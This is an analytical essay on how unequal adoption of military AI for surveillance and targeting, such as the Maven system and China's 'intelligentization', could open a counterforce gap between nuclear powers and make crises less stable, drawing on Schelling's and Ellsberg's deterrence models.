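# Uneven adoption of AI intelligence and the risk of a counterforce gap between nuclear powers

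## Nuclear retaliation, counterforce and where AI enters

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if a country would still have nuclear weapons after being attacked, so nuclear-armed countries keep part of their forces underground, on road vehicles or under the sea, where an enemy would struggle to find or destroy them. Finding these weapons largely means sorting through photographs, radar images, sound recordings and intercepted signals. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from examples, does this sorting quickly, and some countries are adopting it faster than others.

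A country that gets well ahead in adopting AI may become able to destroy much of its rival's retaliatory force without the rival gaining the same ability. A counterforce gap is a large difference between the shares of each other's retaliatory forces that two countries could destroy. Strategists worry about it even where no attack would succeed, because a government that fears losing its weapons may act more dangerously in a crisis. Nine countries have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026), and their arsenals differ a good deal in size. China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035.

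### How retaliation deters

A first strike is a nuclear attack that comes before the other side has used nuclear weapons. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive it. Survivability is the likelihood that a nuclear force, or a stated part of it, can still fire after an attack. Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two rivals could absorb a first strike and still inflict damage that the other would find unacceptable. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's condition for stability, which is that neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

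Nuclear weapons favour the side that retaliates. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, points out that they are small and therefore easy to hide, and that missile defences let some through. The weapons are also so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic for the attacker, who therefore has to find nearly all of them.

Analysts disagree about how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Optimists, as Press calls them, hold that a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost any rational government. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, and that only assured retaliation is enough. Almost all governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was the exception for years, but Press thinks it has now adopted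 the pessimists' view. Much of the argument about AI depends on this disagreement, because a technology that cuts the expected number of surviving missiles from fifty to five will alarm pessimists but barely worry optimists.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is a disarming strike, meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate. A less ambitious form, damage limitation, means destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce retaliation, without expecting to prevent all of it. Green, Long and colleagues (2017) describe the hoped-for result as "a functioning, if brutalized, society" in an exchange of letters in which Green and Long defended the idea against two critics.

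The two aims need very different intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) explains that a disarming strike requires near certainty about every weapon. Leaders who believed an enemy attack was coming anyway, however, might settle for a strike that was good enough.

A country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can try to launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation when sensors report an incoming strike, before any warhead has landed. Somebody has to judge whether the warning is real while the missiles are in flight. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, gives a missile's flight time as about 30 minutes from Russia to the United States and about 10 minutes from the North Atlantic off Norway to Moscow. American false alarms have come from a faulty computer chip and from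 a training tape that a technician played without telling the warning centre's staff.

### How the weapons survive

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile. Adversaries know where silos are, so silos rely on hardening, which protects the missile from a near miss but not a direct hit.

A mobile launcher, or TEL, is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour and survives by moving and hiding. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that launchers hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Crews can move them in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud.

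Missile submarines depend almost entirely on concealment. Seawater blocks radar, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Bombers, by contrast, are easy to find on their airfields and safe only if they leave in time. Press considers this partly an advantage, because dispersing bombers in a crisis protects them and also signals concern to the other side.

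Any nuclear force is harder to destroy if it is larger or more varied. Britain has only submarines, while the United States has silos, submarines and bombers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Russia and China field mobile launchers, while the United States, Britain and France do not. An attacker facing a mixed force has to solve several unrelated problems at once. Hunting down mobile launchers may take time, and the hunt would warn silo and bomber crews.

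### From a sensor to a destroyed launcher

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker has to collect data on the area, detect an object in the data, identify it, track it, pass its position to a weapon that can reach it, and check the result. AI can speed up every step, but several depend on things that software does not supply.

Collection depends on hardware. Press's list includes satellites, drones, undersea vehicles and unattended ground sensors that register vibration, sound or radiation. Synthetic aperture radar, carried on satellites or aircraft, makes images at night and through cloud. Software can direct this equipment better, and one sensor can cue another. Green and colleagues describe a wide-area radar cueing a second instrument, which is sensitive to many wavelengths of light and is used to find the small differences between a decoy and a real missile unit. Software cannot, however,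 produce images of areas that no sensor covers.

Machine learning is already routine in detection. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine-learning tools for much of its initial processing of satellite images, because it collects more than human analysts can review. The gain is therefore easy to believe. The agency's images underlie much American targeting, both nuclear and non-nuclear.

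Identification is harder, because a sensor may record a launcher without anyone recognising it, as happened to coalition aircrews in Iraq in 1991. Loss argued that image-recognition software might not solve this problem, because there are few pictures of real launchers and many of ordinary lorries, so a program can score well by almost never reporting a launcher. Adding artificial pictures enlarges the sample but may lead the program to report launchers that are not there. An opponent can also build decoys or corrupt the training data.

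Loss was describing the software of 2019, and one of these objections, the shortage of pictures, looks less serious now. Winter-Levy said in the same interview with Rodriguez that states probably have plenty of launcher images, many of them from public parades in Beijing. Deception is still a serious objection, because better software gives the defender a reason to deceive better.

Tracking means following a target until a weapon arrives. Horowitz and colleagues treat finding and tracking launchers as the main obstacle to counterforce. AI can combine scattered sightings and predict where a launcher is likely to go, and Winter-Levy thinks it could shrink the area to search and attack by orders of magnitude. But if the sensors lose sight of the launcher, a prediction is only a guess about where it went.

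AI can shorten the time between imaging a mobile launcher and ordering a strike on it, but not the missile's flight time. During a 30-minute flight, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. For a 10-minute flight, the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce both figures, but cutting the flight time to a third, which comes from having weapons close by, still shrinks the area to roughly a ninth.

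An attacker needs new images to check which launchers a strike destroyed. Software can compare them with earlier images in moments, but a working sensor must be in position to take them. Any launcher that the strike missed may fire during this check.

### The arithmetic of survivors

The steps multiply. If five successive steps each succeed 99 percent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 95 percent of the time.

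Suppose an attacker has a 0.95 probability of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and each outcome is independent of the others. On average, five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent. Raising the probability for each launcher to 0.99 reduces the average to one survivor and increases the chance of destroying them all to about 37 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.999 for each launcher. Having more launchers also protects the defender. If there were only 20, a probability of 0.95 for each would give the attacker a 36 percent chance of destroying them all.

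Cutting the average number of surviving weapons from 50 to five is a very large gain for damage limitation. But a disarming strike has to leave no survivors, and the chance of that is still close to zero even when each weapon has a 0.95 probability of being destroyed.

All of this assumes independence, which AI gives a particular reason to doubt. A single recognition program, trained on one set of pictures, may examine every image of every launcher, so a new kind of netting that fools it once will probably fool it everywhere. Horowitz and colleagues note that an opponent can craft false data that neural networks misidentify with high confidence, so the program's confidence scores would not reveal the error.

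In an extreme case, the defender has a 5 percent chance of having a disguise that defeats the program completely; otherwise the program finds every launcher and the attack destroys them all. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still five. But the attacker now has a 95 percent chance of complete success and a 5 percent chance of destroying nothing. If each launcher's survival were independent of the others', the chance of complete success would be 0.6 percent, and the chance of 20 or more surviving would be negligible.

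Shared errors therefore concentrate the risk of a disarming strike in a single event, and the attacker has to know how likely that event is. Exercises can measure ordinary misses but reveal little about a disguise that the defender is saving for a war. Loss observes that the only full test of a system for such a strike is to use it on the real target, at the risk of nuclear war. Lalwani imagined advisers telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and doubted that the president would order a nuclear attack on that basis. The defender's leaders, however, cannot be sure that a president would refuse.

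### The new era of counterforce, and its critics

The best-known case that the odds are moving towards the attacker comes from Lieber and Press (2017) in *The New Era of Counterforce*, and it does not rest mainly on AI. They argue that technological advances are undermining the ability of states to hide and protect their arsenals. They agree with the older view that neither superpower could have carried out an effective disarming strike from the mid-1960s to the end of the Cold War. But they argue that computers have since changed this by improving weapon accuracy and remote sensing (the observation of targets from a distance).

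*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief drawn from the article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. Small improvements in accuracy matter this much because a warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power. Press calculates that halving the typical miss distance allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful to be just as effective. Smaller explosions set off higher above the ground would cause far less fallout, and greater accuracy also allows conventional weapons to destroy some targets.

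Lieber and Press point to several trends that weaken concealment. Sensors have become more varied and persistent, and AI helps to pick out moving or hidden targets from noisy data. The United States and Russia also have far fewer weapons than in the Cold War, which leaves fewer targets to hit. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They also argue that if survivability can erode, states have good reason to keep competing. Avey (2023) places them among the critics of the "nuclear revolution", the theory that nuclear weapons make victory impossible, and so make security plentiful and arms races pointless.

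In a 2018 letter to a physicists' newsletter, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT raised the central objection. They found the article's argument about silos technically credible but of limited importance, since only Russia and the United States then kept a significant fraction of their weapons in silos. They thought its argument about sensors was much weaker, because it listed only the gains of those trying to find weapons. Those hiding weapons improve too, with electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons among other things, and without comparing the two sides' gains nobody can say who comes out ahead. Alvin Saperstein, in a letter published beside theirs, added that nothing in the article threatened submarines in the deep ocean.

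Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, was more sympathetic but made two related complaints. He said that the evidence on submarines came from the Cold War, because current information is secret, and that a calculation about North Korea's roads does not apply to countries the size of Russia or China. He also noted that the survival of small arsenals has always been doubtful, and that great powers have considered disarming strikes on them but never carried one out. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, continued the dispute in the journal that had published the original article.

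The objection about one-sided lists is good, but it applies in both directions. Green and colleagues warn of the "fallacy of the last move", which is naming a countermeasure as though nobody could counter it in turn. Finer sensors, for example, may defeat the decoys used against radar. Lieber and Press have shown that hardening protects less than it did. They have also shown that concealment takes more effort than it used to, but that is well short of showing that it fails.

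In their answer to Carr and MacDonald, they concede that countermeasures can work, and say this is why rich and technically advanced countries will keep their forces secure more easily than poor ones. If so, the same technology affects arsenals differently, and the International Security brief describes a widening gap between stronger and weaker nuclear powers. AI may make such a gap hard to see. Winter-Levy pointed out to Rodriguez that a country that only gets better at processing the intelligence it already collects builds nothing new for a rival to observe, so the rival may not learn that it has fallen behind.

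## How unevenly nuclear powers are adopting AI for surveillance and targeting

The United States has published far more about its military AI than any other nuclear power. Most of it concerns Maven, a targeting programme that American forces relied on in the 2026 war with Iran. China's military journals discuss the country's plans and, fairly openly, its difficulties. Public evidence on the other seven nuclear powers is patchy at best, so any comparison of the nine partly reflects how much each one discloses.

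### Maven, the American system

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. Attempts to automate this kind of work had disappointed for four decades. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), attributes Maven's success to its narrow first task of labeling vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it.

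Two products now share the name Maven. NGA Maven recognises objects in imagery, and Palantir's Maven Smart System combines those detections with other intelligence on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of Palantir's system. The system takes in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024.

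Maven's recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The system then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could strike the target. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven therefore speeds up most of the work of finding and destroying a target, but not collecting the images or flying the weapon.

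Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These users work in the military services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its own access on 1 October.

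In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. NGA's director said that one unit had cut the time between sensing a target and attacking it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). In the Iran war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. They struck 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

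These numbers come from officials and exercises, and they measure how many targets a staff can process, not how many it identified correctly. Planners can also prepare strikes on buildings and airfields months ahead. A high daily total is therefore weak evidence that a military can find a hidden launcher.

Accuracy figures are older and less impressive. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into Maven's first combat trials, its software identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites a later comparison, reported by Bloomberg, in which the software identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts identified 84 percent. The tests differed, so the two results do not show a decline in the software's accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now states that the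 agency's models meet or exceed human performance, but gives no figures.

Even if that is true, a program that matches analysts who are right 84 percent of the time falls far short of the 99.9 percent chance per launcher that a reliable disarming strike on 100 launchers would need. Looking repeatedly at the same area raises the odds, unless the same disguise works every time.

Despite Maven's popularity, American analysts still do much of their imagery work by hand. Pierson writes that they scan images themselves and treat software as advice, even where it outperforms them. This seems to conflict with Austin Long's account of machine learning doing much of NGA's initial processing, but both can be right if analysts then repeat the software's work. Pierson is also arguing for faster adoption, and her information stops in early January 2026, before the war doubled the number of Maven users.

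Her explanation of the delay applies directly to missile launchers. Knowing that an object is a tank may be enough for general analysis, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. That takes labelled pictures of each variant, updated as the opponent changes its equipment and camouflage. Secrecy rules often keep those pictures from the engineers who need them. Approval procedures then freeze a model at purchase, though it should keep learning from new data.

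Outsiders may find it harder to follow the Pentagon's adoption of AI now that it has rebranded its chief AI office, which it did in November 2026. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts are urging the new office to publish the kind of information the old one did.

### Satellites that follow moving vehicles

An ordinary reconnaissance satellite photographs a launcher only at isolated moments. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by how their motion changes the radar echo, so a series of satellites carrying it could, in principle, follow a launcher along a road. If the launcher stops, the radar can no longer detect it, and another kind of sensor has to track it.

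The United States has tracked moving ground targets mostly from aircraft, including the E-8C, which it has retired. Satellites can cover the interior of a large hostile country, where such aircraft could not safely fly. The first satellites dedicated to ground targets will not launch before 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to ‘enable’ GMTI* (2025). Those launching sooner carry optical sensors and a modest radar, and the military built them mainly for other purposes. The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, has also put more than 100 satellites into low orbit in recent years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Zeroes in on Targeting from Orbit, but Timeline Unclear*.

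The U.S. Space Force is seeking more money for tracking satellites, but not all of it should be counted as preparation for hunting launchers. For fiscal 2027 it requested $1.02 billion to buy satellites that track targets on the ground, up from the $154 million Congress approved the year before. It requested about seven times as much, $7.06 billion, for satellites that track aircraft and other airborne targets, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026). The largest announced contract, $4.16 billion for SpaceX, is also for tracking airborne targets, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*.

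Staffing is at an earlier stage than the satellites. The Space Force activated its first squadron for the mission on 31 July 2026, in temporary quarters in North Dakota. *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre, 2026) describes a planned constellation of hundreds of satellites tracking targets on land, at sea and in the air. The squadron is due to have 45 posts in 2027 and 61 in 2028, if Congress funds them. The Space Force keeps the technical details secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a vehicle would go unseen between satellite passes, the most important figure for a mobile launcher.

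### China's "intelligentization"

China's leader, Xi Jinping, describes military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, and "informatization" connects them and digitises the data they produce. "Intelligentization" applies AI to that data so that commanders can decide and act faster. The stated aim is a world-class military by mid-century.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent guide to how Chinese officers think about using AI for surveillance and targeting. The four RAND researchers read more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 publications with links to the Chinese military. They found a heavy emphasis on the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it, which Maven is also designed to support. The military's official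 newspaper ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen the kill chain.

In the same literature, Chinese writers acknowledge serious obstacles, including scarce data, inadequate algorithms, and commanders who do not understand AI well enough to use it. They also worry that AI will bring new weaknesses, such as hidden backdoors, exposure to cyberattacks, and "information cocoons" in which commanders see only what confirms their existing beliefs. Wang and colleagues noticed that the writers paid little attention to the risk of escalation.

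The complaint about data is much like Pierson's, but China probably has the harder problem, because the United States has spent most of this century collecting and labelling imagery from real wars, while China has not fought a major one since 1979. Pierson still warns that Chinese forces could soon detect movements across a whole theatre in near-real time while Americans wait for human review. Specialists on each side seem to see their own bureaucracy's faults more clearly than the other's. Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what units do. Officers who want a bigger research budget also have a motive to stress the shortcomings.

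China has plenty of sensors. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current to July 2026, credits China's military with access to more than 510 satellites capable of surveillance, including radar satellites, and describes them as a danger to American aircraft carriers, expeditionary forces and air wings. The Space Force has an interest in portraying the threat as large, but satellites are hard to hide, so the count is unlikely to be far wrong.

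China relies partly on mobile launchers for nuclear retaliation, while the United States does not. Better radar satellites and recognition software therefore help the United States against China's nuclear force more than they help China against the American one.

### The other seven

Russia's space programme has declined, from an average of at least 26 launches a year between 1995 and 2015 to 17 in 2025. Russia still operates advanced imaging satellites, but the U.S. Space Force reports that it relies increasingly on commercial images, including some that Russian private military companies bought from a Chinese firm. To hide its missiles as they deploy, Russia has since 2018 equipped five of its missile divisions with Peresvet, a laser that can blind satellite sensors. Russian forces have gained extensive experience with AI in drones during the war in Ukraine, but there is little evidence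 that they use AI to look for Western nuclear weapons.

Britain and France have access to American methods through NATO. The alliance's own version of Maven became fully operational on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. In September 2025, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on military AI, including targeting. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* values the partnership at up to £750 million over five years. France has its own reconnaissance satellites and set up a defence AI agency in 2024. Neither country has enough warheads to attempt a disarming strike on Russia, however good its intelligence becomes.

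Israel has used AI heavily in combat. Its military has acknowledged that a system called the Gospel recommends targets in Gaza, but none of Israel's regional enemies has nuclear weapons to target. India operates its own radar-imaging satellites, while Pakistan depends largely on satellites that China built. North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit only in November 2023. Public evidence about military AI in India, Pakistan and North Korea is thin, and hardly any of it concerns nuclear targets.

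### What spreads in months and what takes years

AI models spread quickly. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so any government can download one and run it on its own secure computers. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so a government with early access to a stronger, unreleased model could be more than three months ahead.

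Even a longer lead might not matter much for surveillance. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, argue that a military needs a good enough model rather than the most advanced one, built by people who understand the data and connected to a system that acts on the result. Adapting an existing model to a particular task takes modest computing power, but it requires good examples of the thing to be recognised. Nobody can download a set of labelled radar images of a rival's launchers in every season.

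Secure computing also takes a long time to build. The Pentagon cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre, so it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones. The official who gave Harper the user figures called computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. Adoption also depends on satellites that take years to design and launch, factories for precise weapons, and trained analysts. Cheaper AI-aided manufacturing may eventually shorten some of this work, but the American schedule for ground-tracking satellites extends to 2028 and beyond.

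Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, had already proposed a general explanation for such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much organisational change it requires. The financial cost is lower if each unit is cheap and civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is greater if a military has to retrain its people and rethink its main tasks, which is hardest for older institutions that rarely experiment. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required major organisational change, so few navies mastered them and the leaders stayed ahead for decades. When an innovation is cheap but requires major organisational change, newcomers may overtake established powers.

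On Horowitz's theory, a language model should spread more easily than a system for tracking launchers because it is cheap to copy and easy to try out. The tracking system is more like the aircraft carrier. It needs an expensive satellite constellation, and intelligence agencies, space operators and missile crews have to share data and work at the same speed. Money is the first barrier for Pakistan and North Korea. The United States and China can afford the system, and their own experts complain mainly about data, training and institutions. If Horowitz is right, a lead in finding launchers could last for years even while the lead in models lasts only months.

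Maven's history mostly supports him. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation behind the 20-person result, spent years refining the system in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire. The Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent budget programme only in March 2026, nine years after the project began. But the number of users doubled within nine months of that year, so a war can evidently speed up an institution's adoption. Opening an account is easier than reorganising a headquarters, though, and the user figures don't show which of the two happened.

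### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American companies make the strongest publicly available models, but until 2026 Maven's language features ran only on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had been the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks. When it and the Pentagon renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

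The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would reach Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that connecting a new model to such networks takes a lot of work. Trump allowed six months for the change, twice as long as Raschka's gap between the best closed and open-weight models. The dispute over contract terms could therefore delay the American military by more than the country's published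 lead over models that anyone can download.

The damage in this case was limited. American forces reportedly used Claude through Maven during the Iran war. Separate computer-vision software finds the objects in the images. Still, a country could lead in AI models while its targeting staff used an older model or waited for a replacement.

### When an AI lead becomes a counterforce gap

A lead in AI can open a counterforce gap only if the leading country also has the necessary sensors, nearby weapons and command links, and if its software can recognise the rival's launchers in their wartime disguise. The United States is closer to meeting these conditions than any other country, but it has not yet launched satellites dedicated to tracking ground vehicles.

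A counterforce gap also requires the rival to fall behind at hiding its nuclear forces. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) lists the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI among the main factors that determine nuclear risk. Defenders can also use open-weight models to test their camouflage against the kind of software a rival would use to detect it. Russia's lasers show that a country with a weakening space programme can still make a stronger space power's satellites less useful.

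A counterforce gap also requires the leading country's weapons to stay much safer than its rival's, which depends on the kinds of nuclear forces each country has as well as on its AI. Two countries could adopt AI at the same pace and still end up with a gap if one kept its missiles on mobile road launchers and the other kept them on submarines.

Finally, the lead has to last longer than the rival needs to respond. New satellites take years to deploy, and the rival can watch them go up and use that time to build more missile launchers or hide them differently. Winter-Levy observed that a rival gets no such warning of a software upgrade. The sharpest change would therefore come from a country that already had the sensors in orbit and suddenly became much better at analyzing their data.

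## Why a one-sided ability to find weapons can make a crisis more dangerous

Two nuclear rivals can end up in a war neither wants if each fears the other will strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, each holding a gun. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be glad to let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, even if the other would shoot only out of the same fear.

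Schelling asked whether fear could feed on itself like this between people who calculated instead of panicking. His answer, which also appears in *The Strategy of Conflict*, is more reassuring than the story. Suppose each side knows how likely the other is to attack through irrationality or error. If the chance is low enough that both would rather wait, each knows this about the other, so neither has to fear an attack driven by the other's fear. Peace therefore holds until the chance reaches a threshold where it is too high for either side, and both attack at once.

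In Schelling's model, fear builds up gradually once he adds a warning system that makes mistakes. A government that grows more afraid of attack can order its officers to act on weaker evidence. They will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms, so the country becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and loosens its own rules. These adjustments may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

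A country that becomes much better at finding its rival's weapons lowers its own threshold for attacking and gives the rival a reason to act on weaker evidence.

### The threshold for striking first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, defined the "critical risk" for nuclear rivals as the chance of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting.

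A simple version needs three quantities. Let *F* be the damage that the leading country would suffer if its rival struck first with its full force. Let *S* be the damage from the weapons that would survive the leading country's own first strike, and let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the rival will strike. Waiting then costs *q* × *F* on average, and striking costs *S*. Striking does less damage to the leading country if

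*q* > *S* / *F*.

Suppose the rival can deliver 100 warheads and five would survive a first strike. If every warhead does the same harm, the threshold is 5/100, or 5 percent. But the rival would probably aim its first few warheads at the largest cities. If the first five would do 40 percent of the harm of all 100, the threshold is 40 percent.

| Warheads surviving, out of 100 | Threshold if every warhead does equal harm | Threshold if the first five do 40 percent of the harm |
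|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 81% |
| 20 | 20% | 61% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | 24% |

The right-hand column assumes that harm rises smoothly, in proportion to the number of warheads raised to the power 0.31. The figures are invented, but the difference between the columns matters. If the first few warheads cause most of the harm, even an attacker that expects only one to survive should wait unless it thinks the chance of being struck has reached about one in four.

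The average number of survivors can also be misleading. If each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, an average of five survivors gives a threshold of just under 40 percent in the right-hand column. If the attack instead relies on one recognition program with a 95 percent chance of finding every launcher and a 5 percent chance of finding none, the average harm is only 5 percent of the maximum, and the threshold falls to 5 percent. A government that cared only about average harm would be much more tempted to attack with the all-or-nothing program, though a cautious one might refuse to run even a 5 percent risk of full retaliation.

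The formula also leaves out most of what would restrain a government, including the people it would kill, the fallout and the reaction of its allies. If these were together 20 percent as bad as a full attack, a threshold of 5 percent would rise to 25 percent. Ellsberg's fuller version allows for the possibility that waiting may also do harm, lowering the threshold. A country losing a conventional war has less to preserve by holding back. If defeat would be 20 percent as bad as a full attack, a threshold of 40 percent would fall to 25 percent.

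Ellsberg's own example was a proposal to put slow-firing, poorly protected American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them, but a good deal to an American first strike. The Soviet Union would then have had more to lose by waiting, and the United States more to gain by going first, so both sides' thresholds for striking would have fallen. An AI system that finds mobile launchers also helps a first strike more than retaliation, because a launcher that has already fired is hardly worth finding. Ellsberg warned that at a low enough threshold, striking could look rational even on the ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

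### The flaw in "use them or lose them"

The same formula gives the lagging country a very high threshold for striking first, even though people often describe its position as "use them or lose them", meaning that it must fire its missiles before the enemy destroys them. Suppose the leading country has 1,000 warheads and the lagging country could destroy 100 of them by striking first. That would reduce the attack on the lagging country from 1,000 warheads to 900, so its threshold is 90 percent if harm is proportional to the number of warheads, and about 97 percent under the table's other assumption.

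The probability of attack needed to justify striking first could be higher still. A disarming strike is aimed at weapons, while retaliation for an attack on cities might well be aimed at cities. The lagging country could then suffer less from being struck first than from striking first. In that case, which Ellsberg mentioned in a footnote, even certainty of an attack would not make an all-out first strike worthwhile.

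The slogan is wrong because a government's goal is to protect the country, not to save its weapons. Firing all of them at an enemy with 900 more would bring about the destruction that the weapons were supposed to prevent.

A government's fear of losing its nuclear weapons can still be dangerous in narrower circumstances. The government may believe that an attack has already begun and be deciding whether to retaliate. Its leaders may expect to be killed or overthrown whatever they do, or they may hope that using one or two weapons will stop a war they are losing. So this fear is more likely to change how the government handles its weapons than to produce a deliberate all-out attack.

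### What the lagging country might do instead

The *Introduction* to a collection of essays on strategic stability in the *Texas National Security Review* lists changes a country might make if its nuclear forces became vulnerable, including launching on warning, delegating authority to commanders and lowering the threshold for nuclear use. A government might also disperse its weapons if it had a few hours, or build more if it had a few years.

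Dispersal is the least dangerous of these once it is complete, because launchers have left their bases, submarines are at sea, and more weapons would survive an attack. But dispersal takes time. If it would raise the number of surviving weapons from five to 50, a leading country that was considering a strike would have to act before dispersal was complete. Meanwhile, that country's satellites would show nuclear missiles moving into the field, which might look like preparation for an attack.

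Crews would also be handling live weapons in a hurry. China and India typically store their warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Such countries would have to join the two before they could fire.

A state that launches on warning does not need its missiles to survive an attack, but it has to trust the warning. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, think Russia has moved towards this policy. Around 2000, Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It has since invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which would probably not survive an attack without active defences. Geist and Lohn attribute the change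 to fear that the United States could find the mobile missiles, and conclude that Russia now intends to fire during an attack rather than after it. But the Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile, so fear of American surveillance may be only part of the reason.

A belief that the enemy can carry out a disarming strike also makes a false alarm more convincing. Suppose a warning system produces a certain signal in 90 percent of real attacks and on 1 percent of days without one. Officials who reason correctly and initially put the chance of an attack that day at 0.1 percent would raise their estimate to about 8 percent after seeing the signal. If they had initially put the chance at 5 percent, the same signal would raise their estimate to about 83 percent.

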